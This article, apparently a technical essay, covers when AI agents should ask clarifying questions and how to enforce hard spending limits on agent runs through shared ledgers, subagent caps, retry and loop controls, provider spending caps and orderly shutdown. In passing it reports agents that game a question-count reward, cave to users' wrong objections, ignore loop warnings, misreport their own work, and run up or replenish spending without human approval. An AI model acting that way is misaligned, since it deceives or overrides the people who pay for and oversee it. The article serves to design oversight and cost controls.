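An agent that asks 50 questions to close four of five gaps has 8% precision and 80% recall, so it scores only 14.5%. An agent that never asks closes no gaps and gets no credit. Trinh and colleagues used a version of this score as the reward for training a 32-billion-parameter model. They report that the model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and that the gains carried over between database and software work.

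This is some of the best evidence that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask, but the score has two weaknesses as a reward. Every task contains gaps, so the agent never practises on a task where it should ask nothing. The formula also counts repeats of a good question as relevant. An agent that closes all four gaps in a task with four good questions, but also asks four irrelevant ones, scores 67%. Repeating one of the good questions twelve times would raise its score to 89%. The version of the formula used in training may have prevented this.

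*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous query when prompted to, but frequently answer it directly instead of asking what the user meant. Giving them retrieved documents made this worse. If a model can already recognise ambiguity, a developer may be able to get better questions by changing how the agent works, without further training.

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster tested coding agents that could ask for missing information. They used real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with important details left out of the descriptions. In one setup, one agent watched for missing information while another edited the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask.

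A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives further figures from the study's June revision. Sonnet solved 54.8% of the tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full description, so the pair recovered almost all of the difference. The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging three per task. It solved 76.9% of the tasks where it didn't ask, about the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. If those two figures cover the same tasks, asking raised the success rate on the other tasks from about 44% to 66%.

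With Kimi K2.6, the same arrangement asked questions on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7, but it also solved 69.4%, so the extra questions didn't improve the overall result. Edwards and Schuster first described the system's uncertainty as well calibrated. A revised abstract of *Ask or Assume?* refers instead to its "information-seeking behavior", which is more accurate because a count of questions doesn't measure confidence.

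An answer can also lead the agent to use more tokens. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying unclear goals would raise the success rate by about 15 percentage points. Where the goal was missing, clarification would also lead agents to use about 17,800 more tokens, because they would finish work they had otherwise left undone. An agent with a tight token budget may therefore have a reason not to ask, even when the question itself doesn't count against that budget. Clarification did much less to stop agents from violating constraints.

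### The person who is asked

Trinh and colleagues note that coding products already let agents ask questions, through a tool in Claude Code and interactive modes in Codex and Cursor, but say that agents rarely use these features at the right time. Their own test used models in a research program, and the "human" was a Llama model that looked up the answer in a list or replied "irrelevant question". Wang and colleagues also found that agents seldom asked for clarification in *DeskCraft*, where Kimi K2.5 played the user. Tests with simulated users can show whether an agent asks, but not how often real users interrupt it or whether people begin to approve its requests without reading them.

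A simulated user who is always right also makes asking look better than it is. In the earlier reward example, with a penalty of 0.2 for asking, a user who is right only 90% of the time reduces the average reward for asking from 0.8 to 0.6. The threshold for acting alone then falls from 90% to 80%. An agent trained with a user who is always right would still ask when its own chance of being right was 85%, although acting alone would earn 0.7. *Act or Escalate?* has the same problem because it treats escalation as a sure way to avoid an error, but a hotel manager doesn't know whether a guest will cancel.

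People may also give wrong answers confidently. Lin and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2024) in which assistants trained on people's preferences sometimes abandoned a correct answer after a user doubted it. An agent that does this can turn a correct decision into a wrong one by asking. It should learn to weigh a reply as evidence, except where the person is deciding what they want or what the agent may do.

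Training with simulated users can also leave out the delay in getting a reply from a person. If every reply arrives at once, the agent learns that questions take no time. In a small deliberation experiment by Li and colleagues, a policy trained without delays did badly when delays were real. Lin and colleagues also describe a study of safety-critical deployments in which unclear hand-offs to people, slow coordination and outdated data contributed more than model error to several failures. Hand-offs should be clearer if the agent states what it has done, what it doesn't know and when it needs a reply.

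Escalating more often can make an agent less safe, because a reviewer with too much to check becomes less careful. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, five of them wrong. A reviewer who has to check all 100 hurries and catches 30% of the errors, or 1.5 on average. If the agent instead sends only the 20 actions it is least sure of, and these include four of the errors, the reviewer has time to catch 80% of them, or 3.2 on average. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a reviewer's accuracy can depend on how much the agent escalates, which is why a developer should test the two together. The benefit also depends on how well the agent ranks its doubts. If the 20 actions included only one of the errors, the reviewer would catch 0.8 on average, fewer than by checking all 100.

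## Which limits must stay outside the model?

Training makes an expensive run less likely but doesn't rule one out. Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs a day, of which 999 cost $1 each and one gets stuck and costs $3,000. The average is about $4, so an agent trained to keep its average cost below $5 would meet its target. Limiting the share of runs that overspend doesn't cap the size of an overrun either. Even if every agent met the 5% target that Lamb and colleagues set in training, the company could still have 50 overruns a day, of any size. The researchers note that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff".

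Fortune (2026) reports a broader version of this argument from a team at T54, which calls the difference between probable reliability and an enforceable guarantee a "guarantee gap". The team argues that it is rational for users who can't limit their losses to give agents only low-risk tasks. A hard cap can limit monetary losses. In its description of TokenOps, a cost-control system, Microsoft recommends enforcing such limits with ordinary program code, so that no model decides whether its own run should stop.

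### From a single call to the whole run

The software can apply the first check just before each model call, when it can count the input tokens and set a maximum for the output. Suppose a run has $0.30 left, and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The next call has to read 50,000 tokens, which costs $0.15, and may write up to 16,000, which costs up to $0.24. The call could therefore cost $0.39, so the software has to lower the maximum output to 10,000 tokens or refuse the call. TokenOps includes such a check. If a tool's price depends on its result, the developer has to set a maximum price first.

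Limits on a single turn, such as a maximum output or a timeout for each tool, prevent one step from using up the budget, but they don't limit the total. If each turn may cost up to 10 cents, 20 turns can cost $2 and 15,000 turns can cost $1,500 without any turn exceeding its limit. The accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill averaged a little over $3 a call, so a limit of $5 per call might not have stopped it.

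A maximum number of turns limits total spending only loosely, because one turn can cost many times as much as another. A run budget limits spending directly, but every part of the run has to share one count of the money spent. Microsoft's developers at first gave a run a budget of $2 and split the work between two agents in separate processes, each of which counted its own spending from zero. The run could therefore spend $4 while both agents passed every check. The developers fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger.

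By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the ledger and updates the shared one after each call, which is fast but can allow some overspending. A strict check reads the shared ledger before every call, which adds a short network delay. When calls run in parallel, the software also has to reserve each call's worst-case cost at the moment it checks the balance. Otherwise it could approve ten simultaneous calls against the same unspent $0.30.

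### Subagents, retries and loops

Subagents can make total spending large even when each agent's limit is modest. Suppose each agent may make 20 calls at up to 10 cents each, and each call may launch three subagents with the same allowance.

| Subagents allowed | Maximum calls | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $2 |
| One level | 1,220 | $122 |
| Two levels | 73,220 | $7,322 |

No agent in this example exceeds its own limit. To cap the total, the developer has to limit how many subagents a run may create, or make them all spend from the run's budget. Limiting how many may work at once slows the spending but does not cap the total.

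Retries also multiply. If an agent attempts a failed action three times, the tool sends each request three times, and the network library beneath it retries in the same way, one failure leads to 27 requests. It is safer to let only one layer retry and to count every attempt against the run's budget. The software should also distinguish between errors, because a busy server may recover in a few seconds, while a corrupted ledger entry will usually cause the same failure every time.

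A timeout ends the agent's wait, but not necessarily the work it was waiting for. If a payment request times out, the bank may already have made the payment, and a second request could pay the supplier twice. Software can prevent this by sending the same unique identifier with every attempt at a payment, if the bank's system uses the identifier to discard duplicates.

The software detects simple loops by recording each call's tool, arguments and result, and looking for recent matches. When the same action and result keep recurring, TokenOps inserts a correction into the conversation, and halts the run if the repetition continues. The halt is necessary because a message may have no effect. For example, one Google customer's shopping assistant ignored an error about repeated calls. Some repetition is legitimate, though. An agent that checks every minute whether a program has finished makes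 identical calls and gets identical results, so a developer should exempt that call and give it a time limit instead.

Exact matching misses loops in which the wording changes, such as when two agents keep asking each other for confirmation. A looser similarity test catches more of these loops but also interrupts useful work more often. The run budget is the fallback for any loop the detector misses.

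Microsoft tested these measures together in 27 trials. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents per run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The trials were few and cheap, and the system's developers ran them. Part of the saving may come from switching to a cheaper model near the limit. Microsoft acknowledges that a cost cap doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so the results don't show that the cheaper runs were equally good.

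### What the model providers enforce

Model providers offer spending controls, but these differ in what they cover and whether they stop further spending. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that sets a token allowance for a whole agent run. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Mistral's *Usage limits* describe monthly spending caps. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* introduces a similar cap for each project, and Google Cloud offers one that also covers its agent platform and coding tools.

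| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, task budget | One agent run, in tokens | The model sees a countdown, but nothing stops the run |
| Anthropic, maximum output | One request | The server cuts off the response |
| Anthropic, spend limit | An organisation or workspace | The server rejects requests |
| OpenAI, spend alert | An organisation or project, per month | OpenAI sends a notification, and requests continue |
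| OpenAI, hard spend limit | An organisation or project, per month | The server rejects requests, possibly after a slight overrun |
| Google, project spend cap | A Gemini API project, per month | The cap takes effect after about ten minutes, and the customer pays for the overrun |
| Google Cloud, project spend limit | A project, per month | Usage beyond the included quota stops |
| Mistral, spending limit | A workspace, per month | The server rejects requests |

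None of these controls enforces a limit on a whole run. Anthropic calls its task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and suggests combining it with a maximum output to get a hard cap. But the maximum output applies to each request separately, so a run that can make any number of requests still has no overall limit.

The task budget also differs from the bill because it counts each piece of text once, although the software resends the history every turn. In Anthropic's three-turn example, the budget falls by 19,000 tokens, while the model reads and writes about 36,000. The difference grows with the length of the run. For the ten-turn run in the first section, the budget would count fewer than 20,000 of the 100,000 tokens read.

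A task budget still helps an agent pace its work and finish with a summary. Anthropic warns that the model may refuse the task or stop early if the budget is clearly too small. It recommends measuring how much tasks use without a budget and starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

Monthly caps apply to the whole account and often take effect late, because the provider first has to collect and price the usage records. The accounting agent spent its $50,000 in less than an hour, so a ten-minute delay would have cost more than $8,000. Alerts about cloud services can take much longer. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, typically updates its budget data every 8 to 12 hours, according to Amazon documentation quoted by Logan Kelly, who writes for Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents.

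A monthly cap is also imprecise, since reaching it stops every other agent on the same account or project. It is still worth having because it also limits spending that isn't part of any legitimate run. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that attackers used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for three weeks. METR could not set a spending limit on its keys at the time.

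Whoever is spending must not be able to raise the spending limit. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that a developer at the security firm OX Security, who wasn't an administrator, could raise the company's limit in the coding tool Cursor to more than $1 million. OX Security also built an attack that used two malicious links, one to raise the limit and another to start endless requests. An agent with access to a billing page could do both by mistake.

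Providers can also change what a limit does. Willison, in *OpenAI*, quoted a notice that requests above a project's monthly cap would be rejected. In a later forum thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer wrote that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. According to its current documentation, OpenAI again offers hard limits, but customers have to switch them on. A company can check whether its limit blocks requests by setting a very low one on a test project and exceeding it.

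### Costs that the token meter misses

An agent can also spend money through its tools. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join and index a hobbyist computer network. Its operator shut it down after about 24 hours and reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30. According to Kelly's summary, the operator later said AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator blamed the agent for repeatedly deploying the same template, which duplicated its machines and other services each time. These figures come from the operator, who was asking for donations, and nobody has confirmed them independently.

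A limit on model spending doesn't cover the cost of machines an agent launches. Launching a machine takes a few hundred tokens, but the machine then costs money every hour, even after the agent has stopped. Twenty machines at $2 an hour would cost $2,400 over 60 hours. The software that runs the agent can include this cost in the run budget by giving each machine a fixed lifetime and reserving the full price before launch. For a $2-an-hour machine that shuts itself down after three hours, the software would reserve $6.

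Cloud providers can also refuse a request immediately, without waiting for billing data. As Kelly notes, AWS lets customers limit the number of resources in an account and the actions that a set of credentials allows. These limits can't account for what a particular run has already spent. A check between the agent and its tools can account for that spending if every call goes through it. An agent with its own cloud credentials can bypass the check, so the developer has to remove or restrict those credentials.

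### Stopping a run safely

When a run reaches its limit, the simplest response is to kill the process. That stops the model calls but loses any history held only in memory. Requests already sent to other systems may carry on, and rented machines keep running. If a supervising program automatically restarts the process, a spending counter stored inside it resets to zero. Similarly, the countdown in Anthropic's task budget returns to its full value if a developer's software replaces the history with a summary without passing on the remaining allowance.

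For an orderly stop, a run has to start winding down before the money runs out. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. The software should also reserve enough money to close down the run. If a final report could cost 20 cents and reversing unfinished work another 30 cents, a run with a $5 cap has to end its ordinary work at $4.50.

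The remaining danger is an action left half complete. For example, an agent might move 50 items between two warehouses by subtracting them from one stock record and then adding them to another. If the run stops between the two updates, neither record includes the 50 items. The software should therefore treat the two updates as one action, check beforehand that the budget covers both, and reverse the first if the second fails.

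Before it stops, the software saves the history, the files, the amount spent, and a list of requests and machines still active. It should compile the record of completed actions from its own log, because the model may describe its work incorrectly. The agent can add what remains to be done and which facts it couldn't establish.

Resuming should then require a decision from someone other than the agent. TokenOps refuses all further calls on a halted run until an operator resumes it. Albergotti's account, by contrast, topped itself up more than twenty times in a day, by $5 each time. Monthly caps also let spending resume without a decision, since an agent that is still retrying when the new month begins can start spending again. The person who decides should compare the value of the finished task with the cost of the remaining work, and ignore the money already spent.

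Killing the process at once is still better when the agent's next action could do more harm than leaving an action unfinished. Someone then has to revoke the agent's credentials, shut down whatever it started, and check each outstanding request before anyone runs the task again.
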